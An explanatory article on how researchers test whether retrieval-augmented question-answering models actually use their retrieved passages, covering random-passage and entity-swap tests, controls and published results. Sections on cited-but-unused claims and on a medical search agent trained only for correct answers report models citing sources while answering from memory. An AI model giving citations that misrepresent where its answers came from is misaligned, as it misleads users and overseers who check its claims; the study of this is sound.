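# Entity-swap and random-passage tests of whether question-answering models use the evidence they retrieve

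## Retrieval-based question answering and why accuracy does not show that evidence was used

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions without being given a document that contains the answer. In most systems, a retriever selects passages from a large document collection such as Wikipedia, and a reader, which is a language model, produces an answer from the question and those passages. Researchers call this design retrieve-and-read. Its best-known form today is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which, according to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), remains the dominant way to ground large language models in outside knowledge.

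The reader model often doesn't need the passages, because language models learn many facts in training. A retrieve-and-read system therefore has two sources of knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call them parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its trained weights, and contextual knowledge, which is the content of the passages it receives. People who build these systems generally want contextual knowledge to take precedence, because facts change after training ends and someone who checks an answer against its passage assumes that the answer came from there. A correct answer could have come from either source, so researchers test which one the model used by changing what it receives. They either substitute random passages for the retrieved ones or replace named entities (people, places, dates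 and so on) in the retrieved passages, then check how this affects the answer.

### One question, from retriever to reader

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) includes the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics", from the Natural Questions dataset. The correct answer is Wilhelm Röntgen, who won in 1901.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, contains real Google queries of eight words or more. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. Where the page had them, the annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer inside it, typically a name or a date. The public release has 307,373 training examples. Work on retrieval mostly uses an open-domain version, which withholds the page and keeps only questions with answers of at most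 five tokens (words or pieces of words). That leaves 3,610 test questions.

The retriever runs first. A common choice is Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which uses two neural networks to turn the question and every passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's. For the Nobel question, it would probably return passages about the history of the prize and about Röntgen, along with irrelevant ones about other laureates. Liu and colleagues found that at least one of DPR's top 100 passages contained the correct answer for 86.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions test set.

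Then comes the reader. Many of the experiments on evidence use involve Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. FiD takes 100 passages of 100 words each. It joins every passage and its title to the question and runs each of these bundles through the encoder separately, so no passage affects how the model encodes another, and the cost grows only linearly with the number of passages. The decoder then attends to all the encoded passages at once and writes out an answer. The larger version, with 770 million parameters, scored 51.4% on Natural Questions by exact match, a measure that counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as a reference answer once capitals, articles, punctuation and extra spaces are out of the way. (So a correct answer in an unexpected form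 scores zero.)

Tests that replace entities also need entity linking, which finds the names in a text and matches each to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. In a question about who got the Nobel Prize in Physics, it should link "Nobel Prize in Physics" but not "who got".

Long-form question answering asks for an explanation instead of the short answers discussed so far. Its standard dataset is ELI5, which Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It has 272,000 questions, such as how jellyfish function without brains, and the answers average 130 words. No single string is the correct answer, so Fan and colleagues scored models with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

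They also ran an early comparison of models trained with and without documents. A model trained on questions alone scored 22.7 on ROUGE-L, one variant of the measure, and the same kind of model trained on questions and web documents scored 22.8. Scores this close could mean that the model ignored the documents or that ROUGE-L did not capture their effect. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that ROUGE-L barely separates valid answers from trivial ones, and that many ELI5 validation questions overlap with training questions.

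### Three routes to a correct answer

Suppose FiD answers "Wilhelm Röntgen", and one of its passages names him as the first laureate in physics. The model may have taken the answer from the passage or recalled it from its training text. It may also have copied the answer to a similar training question. The Natural Questions training set contains "who won the first nobel prize in physics", so a model trained on that question and its answer only has to recognise the paraphrase.

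Recall is a plausible explanation for correct answers, because models do well in the closed-book setting, where they get the question but no passages. Izacard and Grave list a closed-book score of 36.6% on Natural Questions for T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. That is about 70% of what FiD scores with retrieved passages. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small language models and found that closed-book accuracy rose with model size. On some benchmarks, passages can add little. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), every model tested correctly answered between 73.0% and 92.8% of CounterFact, a collection of simple facts about named subjects, without seeing any passage.

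It is just as plausible that models copy answers from their training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, annotated 1,000 Natural Questions test questions by hand and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most of the pairs differed by a word or two. They then built a system that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It scored 26.7%, about the same as the 26.5% scored by BART, a closed-book language model. BART scored only 0.8% on questions whose answers never appear in training, so it apparently did little besides copy.

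FiD does much better than that, but it too scores higher on questions with a paraphrase in the training data (71.3%) than on questions whose answers are absent from it (34.5%). Copying does not explain the whole gap. As Lewis and colleagues note, removing familiar answers also removes common ones such as countries and public figures, and the remaining questions are probably harder for any system. Still, Liu and colleagues found that on overlapping questions the closed-book T5 model (81.5%) beat FiD (78.9%), which had a hundred passages. A high score on these questions is therefore very poor evidence that a model read its passages.

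Methods that leave the input unchanged are of limited help in showing whether a model used the evidence. One is to check whether the retriever found it. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) reports accuracy separately for cases with and without complete evidence in the retrieved passages, because a model can answer correctly without it. This exposes answers from memory when the evidence is missing. When the evidence is present, as it was for the Nobel question, a correct answer could still have come from either memory or the passages.

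Another option is to ask each question twice, with and without passages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses roughly this method to sort correct answers into those a model can give from internal knowledge, those that need supplied evidence, and those that need several rounds of retrieval. But this measures what a model can do without passages, and a model that can answer unaided may still take the answer from a passage when given one. In the same experiments, models sometimes answered correctly without context but incorrectly with retrieval, so the passages were influencing answers even to questions the models could already answer.

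A citation does not show that a model used the cited passage either. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have got it from memory. Six models did this for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims, and the rate depended on how far the false date was from the true one. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that did come from the passages. Automatic checks of whether the passages supported a claim were no better than chance at detecting the remembered ones.

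### Changing the input

Researchers began damaging a model's input to see what it relies on in reading comprehension, where the benchmark supplies both the question and the passage, and the method later spread to retrieval-based question answering. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether popular benchmarks needed both. They made the questions uninformative by assigning them at random while keeping each passage with its answer. In a separate test, they replaced the passages with gibberish, inserting the candidate answers at random positions if the task required choosing among them.

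Some benchmarks came out badly. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of synthetic exercises, models with no usable question still got more than half the answers right. In the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a story, a model got 55.7% of the verbs without a usable passage and 52.5% with the real one. SQuAD, whose answers are spans of a Wikipedia paragraph, held up well. The score there, which measures word overlap with the correct span, fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. (Part of the drop to 4.0 comes from the format, since the model has to select its answer from whatever text it receives.)

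Kaushik and Lipton also found a hint that names matter. On the CNN dataset, which replaces every entity in its news stories with an anonymous label, a model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% when it was not given the passage. On Who-did-What, a news dataset that keeps the real names, accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 41.8%. They suspected that models had memorised attributes of particular entities. The comparison is loose, because Who-did-What offers about 3.5 candidate answers per question while CNN passages contain 26 entities on average, so a guess is much more likely to be right on Who-did-What. But the suspicion is directly relevant to the entity swaps that came later.

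These experiments tested benchmarks, though, not how a particular model uses passages. Kaushik and Lipton trained models on the damaged data, and Fan and colleagues trained a separate model on ELI5 questions alone. A model that never sees a useful passage in training will probably learn to answer without one. Its score shows how well a model can do without useful passages, but not whether a model trained with good passages uses them.

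Tests of evidence use therefore keep the trained model fixed. The experimenter records its answer, edits the input, runs the same model again and compares the two answers. If the model always picks its most likely output, so that chance plays no part, any difference must come from the edit. The comparison is informative because a model that reads the evidence should respond differently to the edit than one that recalls an answer from memory, as the Nobel question shows.

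A random-passage test keeps the question but replaces the retrieved passages with random ones, which might be about ferry timetables or medieval tax law. A model that depends on its passages can no longer find the answer, Röntgen, in them. Over a whole test set, its accuracy should therefore fall sharply, while the accuracy of a model that answers from memory should change little.

In a joint entity swap, the experimenter replaces an entity in both the question and the passages, for example changing the Nobel Prize in Physics to the Fields Medal. The passage now states, falsely, that Wilhelm Röntgen received the first Fields Medal. A model that uses the passage should still answer "Wilhelm Röntgen", while a model that relies on facts memorized in training should switch to Lars Ahlfors, who shared the first Fields Medals, or to another mathematician.

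An answer swap also leaves the question unchanged, but it replaces Röntgen with Marie Curie in the passage. A model that uses the passage should now answer "Marie Curie", while one that answers from memory should still say "Röntgen". Longpre and colleagues give a real example of this failure. They changed Germany to Taiwan in a passage about the United States entering the First World War and asked whom the US fought, and the model still answered "Germany".

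| Test | What changes in the input | Expected if the answer comes from the passages | Expected if the answer comes from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-passage test | Random passages replace the retrieved ones | Answers collapse | Answers stay the same |
| Joint entity swap | A new entity replaces one named in the question, in the question and the passages | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to whatever the model associates with the new entity |
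| Answer swap | A new entity replaces the correct answer in the passage | Answer changes to the new entity | Answer stays the same |

An unchanged answer is evidence that the model read the passage in a joint entity swap, but evidence that it answered from memory in the other two tests. The tests' predictions also differ in how specific they are. Strange input can make a model fail for many reasons, so a collapse in performance is fairly weak evidence of any particular cause. But almost nothing except the edited passage would lead a model to say that Marie Curie won the first Nobel Prize in physics.

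None of these tests distinguishes recalling a fact from copying the answer to a training question. Both rely on information stored in the weights during training, and both would produce the same behaviour in every row of the table. Distinguishing them requires splitting the test questions, much as Lewis and colleagues did.

The table also treats reading and recall as alternatives, but real models seem to mix them. *NanoKnow* found that even with an answer passage in the input, its models were more accurate on questions whose answers had appeared in their training data, but those questions may have been easier. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking the same questions about the same Wikipedia extracts before and after replacing the real entities with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, all nine models tested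 did worse on the invented versions. But their wrong answers were rarely the ones that were true of the real entities. Familiar names apparently helped these models work with the text they were given, which is a mix of reading and recall.

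## Replacing all retrieved passages with random ones

A random-passage test needs only a working question-answering system and the document collection it searches. The experimenter does the following:

1. Run the retriever and reader as usual on a set of test questions, and record the answers.
2. For each question, discard the retrieved passages and draw the same number at random from the same collection.
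3. Give the random passages to the same reader, in the same format and without retraining it, and record its answers again.
4. Compare the two sets of answers, usually by their average score against reference answers.

The test keeps the number and format of the passages fixed, so only their relevance changes. Two groups published results from it in 2021. One found that random passages made almost no difference to a system that wrote long answers, while the other found that they reduced the accuracy of FiD, which gives short answers, to almost zero.

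### Long answers that barely changed

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer tested their own system, which led the public ELI5 leaderboard at the time. Its retriever picks seven paragraph-length passages from Wikipedia. Its reader, a language model with 486 million parameters, takes the question and these passages and writes an answer of about 190 words.

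The reader samples each word from the smallest set of most likely next words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, p, so a lower p gives more predictable text. Krishna and colleagues ran the test at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. Because sampling can change an answer even when the passages stay the same, they compared averages over the validation set.

| Measure | Retrieved, p = 0.6 | Random, p = 0.6 | Retrieved, p = 0.9 | Random, p = 0.9 |
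|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against reference answers | 24.42 | 24.20 | 22.62 | 22.56 |
| Single words shared with the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| Two-word sequences shared with the retrieved passages | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Nouns and numbers found in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 32.4% | 30.2% |

The last three rows compare every answer with the retrieved passages, even when the model wrote the answer from random ones. In the "random" columns, these rows therefore measure how closely an answer resembles passages the model never saw. The nouns and numbers are more informative than the single-word overlap, because much of that overlap comes from words like "the" and "of" (answers share almost 39% of their words even with random paragraphs at p = 0.6).

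That row also has the largest gaps, 2.7 and 2.2 points, so the passages probably had a slight influence. They also made the model very slightly better at predicting the text of reference answers. But a model that relied on the passages to write its answers should show a much larger gap.

A bad retriever could produce the same result, since swapping one set of useless passages for another shouldn't matter. Krishna and colleagues checked this by looking only at the questions, about 23% of the total, for which the retriever found at least one document that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. ROUGE-L at p = 0.6 was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones. So the model made little use of its passages even when they included a supporting document.

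Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, also judged which of two answers was better. At p = 0.6, 40% of ratings favoured the answer written from retrieved passages, 33% favoured the one written from random passages, and 27% were ties. At p = 0.9, 31% favoured the answer from retrieved passages, 37% favoured the one from random passages, and 32% were ties. Each comparison had fewer than 200 ratings, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

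### What ROUGE-L can and cannot register

The ROUGE-L scores are the weakest part of this evidence. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined the measure using the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose this series has length $L$, the reference has $m$ words and the model's text has $n$ words. Recall is then $R = L/m$, precision is $P = L/n$, and ROUGE-L combines them as

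$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

Lin's example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. With $\beta = 1$, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, because three of its four words match in order. "The gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although it reverses who killed whom. An answer of 190 words has many more chances for ordinary words to match in order, whatever the answer is about.

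Krishna and colleagues measured how bad the problem is on ELI5 by scoring text that makes no attempt to answer the question. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation set, and the answer to a random training question scored 16.2. Two existing systems that use retrieval scored 16.1 and 18.5. The longest human answer to each question, scored against the others, got 21.2, less than their own system's 24.4. Yet volunteers preferred that human answer in 68% of ratings at p = 0.6 and the system's in only 14%.

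ROUGE-L also depends on answer length. Cutting the system's answers down to their first 10% lowered the score from 24.4 to 17.4, but cutting them in half lowered it by only one point. If deleting half of every answer changes the score so little, better use of the passages could easily have an effect too small to notice. The scores of 24.42 and 24.20 would therefore be weak evidence on their own, as would the nearly identical scores in the original ELI5 comparison of models trained with and without documents.

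The other measures don't have this defect. Word overlap with the passages doesn't involve a reference answer, so it doesn't matter that ELI5 questions have many good answers. The human ratings depend on judgement, but the same volunteers had a clear preference when they compared the system's answers with human ones, so they could recognise a large difference in quality.

The data support the conclusion that this system hardly used its retrieved passages, but not that it ignored them entirely, because a small difference in accuracy could have gone undetected. Annotators reported that they were often unfamiliar with the topics and found it hard to judge whether an answer was correct. When asked about factual correctness at p = 0.6, they favoured the retrieved passages by 10 to 2, with 9 ties, but these are too few ratings to rely on. At p = 0.9, with 82 ratings, they leaned slightly towards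 the random passages. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) also notes that ROUGE was the only automatic metric Krishna and colleagues examined.

### Why the long-form system could ignore its passages

One explanation that Krishna and colleagues offer is that the model had already seen most of the questions. For 300 validation questions, they retrieved the seven most similar training questions and asked three crowdworkers to judge each pair. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and every one had a training question on a similar topic. The creators of ELI5 had tried to remove such overlap, but their method compared the words in the questions and missed many paraphrases. (An automatic paraphrase detector found overlap for only 46% of the same 300 questions, so the human check made a large difference.)

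With this much overlap, a system can score well without a document collection. Returning the longest answer to any of the seven most similar training questions scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L, more than either of the two existing retrieval systems. It is harder to show that the paper's own model relied on similar training questions. It scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in training and 24.8 on questions without one, which gives no sign of a benefit from overlap. But the second group had only 53 questions, and ROUGE-L might well miss a benefit.

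They also suspect that training did little to teach the model to use the passages. The Reddit users who wrote the answers in ELI5 did not base them on the Wikipedia passages that the retriever finds. Only 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in these answers appeared in the retrieved passages and not in the question, compared with 15.1% for random passages. A model learns to reproduce its training answers, so if the passages contain little of the same content, attending to them does little to improve its predictions.

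### Short answers that collapsed

Liu and colleagues ran the random-passage test on FiD with the Natural Questions test set. They also tried two partial versions that kept some useful passages. The table gives exact-match scores for the full test set and for three groups of questions. "Familiar" questions have a paraphrase in the training set. "New combination" questions combine parts that each appear in training, but never together in one question. "New entity" questions include an entity that appears in no training question. The last two rows are for closed-book models.

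| Input | All questions | Familiar | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, retrieved passages | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| FiD, half random | 53.2 | 78.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| FiD, one gold passage and the rest random | 55.5 | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| FiD, all random | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| BART, no passages | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters), no passages | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |

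FiD got almost everything wrong when it was given only random passages, but it did at least as well as usual when a single gold passage was included among them. So FiD can find the one useful passage and take the answer from it, and its answers depend on having such a passage.

The overall score did not change when half the passages were random. The other half were retrieved passages according to the paper's table but gold passages according to its text. Either way, random text did little harm as long as useful text remained. The reproduction study *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that adding random documents to retrieved ones generally improves performance in a realistic setting.

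The same explanation may partly account for the 55.5. FiD may have improved because it no longer had to deal with misleading passages about the right topic. In experiments where the gold passage was always present, *UNREAL* (2026) found that retrieved distractors lowered scores more than the same number of random passages.

But the 55.5 condition also supplies a gold passage for questions where the retriever had failed to find one, which was 13.9% of the test set. If FiD originally got almost none of these right, answering one in five of them correctly would add about 2.8 points, more than the entire gain of 2.4. The three groups fit this explanation fairly well. The retriever failed on about 17% of the questions in the two unfamiliar groups, and both gained about six points. It failed on only 8% of familiar questions, where the score fell by 4.6 points, perhaps because FiD lost other passages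 that supported the same answer. The experiment can't separate the benefit of removing distractors from the benefit of fixing the retriever's mistakes.

### A collapse does not show that the model knows nothing

The 3.6% score also does not measure what FiD has memorized. BART scored far higher with no passages, although it is smaller than the larger version of FiD. The gap is largest on familiar questions, where BART scored 76.3% and FiD with random passages scored 5.1%. Both models were trained on Natural Questions, so FiD had the chance to learn these answers too.

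FiD may never have learned the answers, because it could copy them from a passage instead. Or it may have learned them, but the random passages stopped it from recalling them. FiD trained on inputs in which the answer was usually somewhere in the passages, so it may pick the most plausible phrase from whatever text it receives. Distinguishing these possibilities would require running FiD itself without passages, and Liu and colleagues report no such run.

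Experiments that test the same model with and without passages suggest that irrelevant text can suppress recall. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) asked small language models questions without passages, then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with retrieved passages. The retriever's top five results contained the answer for only 16.3% of questions, so most of the added text was no help. With the passages, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered only 48.8% of the questions it had previously got right. Even when the first passage contained the answer, it answered only 58.4% correctly.

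Some decline is inevitable when the questions are chosen because the model answered them correctly before, and exact match also penalises correct but wordy answers, but these losses are very large. The instruction to answer from the context doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Pandey used a prompt that allowed a smaller model to fall back on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the original instruction and 19.5% with no passages.

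A capable model may also decline to answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, asked GPT-4 to write long answers using the documents in its prompt. Its answers averaged 480 words with no documents and 37 words with random ones, because it often abstained. GPT-4 could write answers to these questions without documents, so it abstained because of the random documents and the instruction to use them.

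A closed-book run of the same model is therefore a useful addition to the random-passage test. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares retrieval against both no context and irrelevant text of about the same length, using legal questions in Bangla and English.

### Why the two systems behaved so differently

Part of the difference comes from the metrics. Exact match falls to zero when the answer is wrong, but ROUGE-L on ELI5 doesn't fall much below 16 even for an answer to an unrelated question, so the long-form system could have lost at most about eight points by producing fluent text on the wrong topic. The metric can't explain all of it, because the overlap measures and human ratings also differed little between retrieved and random passages.

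The effect of random passages also depends on the form of the answer. In Natural Questions, a good passage usually contains the answer word for word, and Krishna and colleagues suggested that such tasks might not have the problem they had found. For an open-ended question like "What causes traffic?", a model can write many acceptable paragraphs without any particular passage.

Overlap with the training questions is not a fully convincing explanation. ELI5 has more overlap than Natural Questions, but FiD fell from 78.9% to 5.1% even on questions that overlapped with its training set. Overlap can let a model do well without its passages, but it evidently doesn't make the model ignore them.

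How each model was trained probably matters more. FiD learned from passages that usually contained the exact answer, so copying was a good strategy. The ELI5 system learned from passages that shared little with the answers it had to reproduce. Its retriever also wasn't very accurate. On only about a quarter of ELI5 test questions, its top five results included a page that annotators had marked as relevant.

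A test on a different dataset fits this account. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, trained a long-form system on MS MARCO, a collection of answers that crowdworkers wrote to Bing queries. Replacing its passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs lowered ROUGE-L from 24.72 to 22.84. This 1.88-point fall is small in absolute terms, but it is more than eight times the 0.22 points that Krishna and colleagues found at p = 0.6. With random paragraphs, the system also scored lower than a BART model trained without any passages, which scored 23.26.

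MS MARCO answers are closer to the retrieved text than ELI5 answers are. Su and colleagues found that the overlap between the reference answer and its retrieved documents exceeded 0.4 for half of the MS MARCO questions but only 29% of the ELI5 questions. On MS MARCO, the system's ROUGE-L rose to 46.29 on the questions with the highest overlap. On ELI5, it stayed between 26 and 28 at every level of overlap. Long answers can therefore depend on retrieved passages, at least when the training answers do. The comparison is confounded, because Su and colleagues also added a component that scores each sentence as evidence and a pretraining task that encourages the model to rely on documents. They also had no human ratings of the answers written from random passages.

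Chen and colleagues returned to ELI5 but used models that had not been fine-tuned on it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a smaller open model, several sets of documents for each of 271 questions. One set came from people who had searched the web for evidence, another from WebGPT (a model trained to search the web and write long answers), and a third from an ordinary Bing search. For the random condition, they used WebGPT's documents for a different question.

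They then used an automatic classifier to estimate how many sentences in each answer were supported by WebGPT's documents for the question. For GPT-3.5, this was 73.5% when the model received those documents, 33.5% when it received random ones and 34.0% when it received none. For Alpaca, the figures were 59.8%, 27.8% and 32.1%. About a third of the sentences would have had support anyway, because the models can produce some of the same facts without the documents, so the random condition serves as a baseline for measuring the documents' contribution. The classifier makes mistakes (human annotators found support for 85% of the sentences where it estimated 73.5%), but not nearly enough to produce GPT-3.5's 40-point gap.

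This is very different from the 2.7-point gap in nouns and numbers that Krishna and colleagues found on the same dataset, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier model's fine-tuning had rarely included relevant documents and its training questions overlapped with the test questions. Both explanations are plausible, but the newer models were also much larger, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

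Their results also show that comparing only the length of answers can miss the effect of relevance. GPT-3.5 wrote 219 words on average without documents, 185 with WebGPT's documents and 183 with random ones. But in wording and meaning, the answers written from random documents were the closest to those written without documents, while relevant documents changed the answers more.

Replacing the passages can also have an effect on average even if some sentences don't depend on them. When GPT-3.5 and Alpaca had WebGPT's documents in their prompts, human annotators found no support for 11% of GPT-3.5's sentences and 32% of Alpaca's. Across the systems they annotated, the last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to lack support as the others.

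## Choosing the replacement passages and the controls

Removing a model's evidence always changes something else too. Supplying no passages makes the prompt much shorter. Substituting random passages adds irrelevant text, which can interfere with the model's recall or lead it to decline to answer, as GPT-4 often did. A drop in accuracy can therefore have several causes, and the choice of replacement determines which ones the experimenter can rule out.

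### What each replacement isolates

| What the model receives | What this helps to measure | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | How many questions the model can answer from parametric knowledge | The prompt is shorter, and its instructions often have to change |
| One neutral token, repeated to the original length | The effect of losing the content but not the length | The input looks unlike anything in the model's training |
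| Random passages | The effect of relevance, with ordinary text still in place | Irrelevant text can suppress recall |
| Passages retrieved for another question | The effect of relevance, with realistic search results in place | Some may be useful by chance |
| Hard negatives | How easily on-topic text without the answer misleads the model | They add plausible wrong answers |
| The original passages minus one | What that passage adds to the others | Another passage may contain the same fact |

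Passages retrieved for other questions are often a better control than passages drawn from the whole collection. The same retriever returned them, so they resemble real search results in style and, if all the questions come from one field, in subject. They are also easy to obtain, because the experimenter only has to shuffle existing results among the questions. But some may still help the model answer, as when a passage about one heart drug is paired with a question about another.

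If a model loses accuracy when it receives hard negatives, that is evidence that passages influence it, but not that it can tell good evidence from bad. The model may have read the hard negatives closely and picked up a wrong answer from them.

### Why the random and closed-book controls can disagree

Let $A_{\text{ret}}$ be a system's accuracy with its retrieved passages, $A_{\text{rand}}$ its accuracy with random passages and $A_{\text{closed}}$ its accuracy with none. Define two differences:

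$$D_{\text{rand}} = A_{\text{ret}} - A_{\text{rand}}, \qquad D_{\text{closed}} = A_{\text{ret}} - A_{\text{closed}}$$

$D_{\text{rand}}$ measures how much accuracy depends on having the right passages. $D_{\text{closed}}$ measures how much retrieval adds to what the model can do unaided. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{rand}} - D_{\text{closed}} = A_{\text{closed}} - A_{\text{rand}}$$

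which is the accuracy that the model loses when irrelevant text joins a question it would otherwise answer from memory. A masked condition, with accuracy $A_{\text{mask}}$, helps to explain this loss. Roughly speaking, $A_{\text{closed}} - A_{\text{mask}}$ is the cost of a longer prompt and $A_{\text{mask}} - A_{\text{rand}}$ is the cost of the irrelevant words in it.

As an invented example, suppose a system correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions with retrieved passages, 200 with random passages and 550 with none. $D_{\text{rand}}$ is 40 points, which suggests that the system depends heavily on its evidence. $D_{\text{closed}}$ is only 5 points, which suggests that it hardly needs retrieval. These results are compatible because the model can answer most of the questions without passages, but answers 350 fewer correctly when given irrelevant text. If it had answered only 200 questions correctly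 without passages, both differences would be 40 points, and interference from irrelevant text would no longer explain the low score with random passages.

As with any closed-book comparison, a small $D_{\text{closed}}$ does not show that the model ignores its passages. Both differences are also averages, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters answered 25,870 questions without passages, then revised each answer using five retrieved passages. With DPR as the retriever, accuracy rose by 6.3 points. The revisions corrected 9.3% of the answers and made 3.1% wrong, so they changed whether an answer was correct about twice as often as the 6.3-point gain suggests. Comparing the answers question by question avoids this cancellation.

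### Removing or replacing one passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) changed one retrieved passage at a time. They used questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which typically require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each question, a keyword-based retriever picked five passages. The model had to answer from these alone and list the ones it had used.

They then chose a target passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that came from an article the dataset marks as supporting evidence. They reran the model after removing the target, after replacing it with a related passage that did not support the answer, and after adding a second copy of it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

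| Dataset and model | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B (100 questions) | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 (100 questions) | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Duplicating a passage changes the prompt but adds no information, so it tests whether any edit at all would lower accuracy. It had little effect. Replacing the target passage lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing it, so almost all of the drop in accuracy came from losing the evidence rather than from the replacement text.

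Some of the fall may simply reflect obedience. Jain and Vedam told the model to use only the supplied context, and when they removed a passage about a Kansas county, it gave the county's population as "Unknown". But Qwen-3 probably couldn't have done much better from memory. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it got 22% of HotpotQA questions right. (This closed-book run changed the instruction as well as the passages, so the comparison with normal retrieval is not completely clean.)

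Jain and Vedam also varied the difficulty of the replacement passage. The easy replacement was a random passage that did not support the answer, the medium one was the non-supporting passage most similar to the question, and the hard one was the non-supporting passage most similar to the target. Accuracy on about 99 HotpotQA questions was 35.4% with all three.

This is only weak evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't matter. HotpotQA supplies a small set of candidate paragraphs with each question, and the wrong ones are mostly on topic, so even the random replacements were probably fairly hard. With 99 questions, the test could also miss a difference of several points. It is also unclear how far accuracy fell on these questions, because the 58.5% baseline comes from the full 200. Accuracy after replacement was only 27.0% on the full 200, so the 99 may have been easier.

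Removing a single passage can also understate how much a model relies on the whole set. For 51 HotpotQA questions, the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one of them lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. Most of this gap arises because some questions depend on one passage and some on the other. On average, removing both lowered a question's score by only 0.046 more than the worse of its two single removals. But for seven questions, the model still answered when either passage was removed and failed only when both were.

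### Search agents that rely less on what they find

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) examined how this training affects the use of evidence in medicine.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of searching and citing evidence, then trained two versions of it further. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. They rewarded the other for a correct answer only if a separate model judged that every claim in its explanation followed from the search results it cited. The second version also received smaller rewards for strongly supported claims and relevant search results, and a penalty for each search.

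A test of the finished models used 800 questions, 200 from each of four medical benchmarks, and replaced every search result with results for a different question. Another condition replaced the results' content with a note that the search had found no relevant information.

| Training | Accuracy with normal results | With results for other questions | With the "nothing found" note | Fall with results for other questions |
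|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 8.39 points |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 5.18 points |
| Reward for correctness and faithfulness | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 16.62 points |

The model rewarded only for correct answers lost less accuracy than any other, including the fine-tuned model it started from. Reinforcement learning made it more accurate but less dependent on its search results. It still cited them, but the share of its claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. That share was 4.7% in the version rewarded for faithfulness.

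So rewarding only correct answers can produce an agent that searches and cites what it finds but answers largely from memory. Developers would not detect this by measuring accuracy under normal conditions, because the two reinforcement-trained versions were almost equally accurate. The comparison also suggests that developers can reverse the effect with little loss of accuracy, at least on medical exam questions and with a fairly small model.

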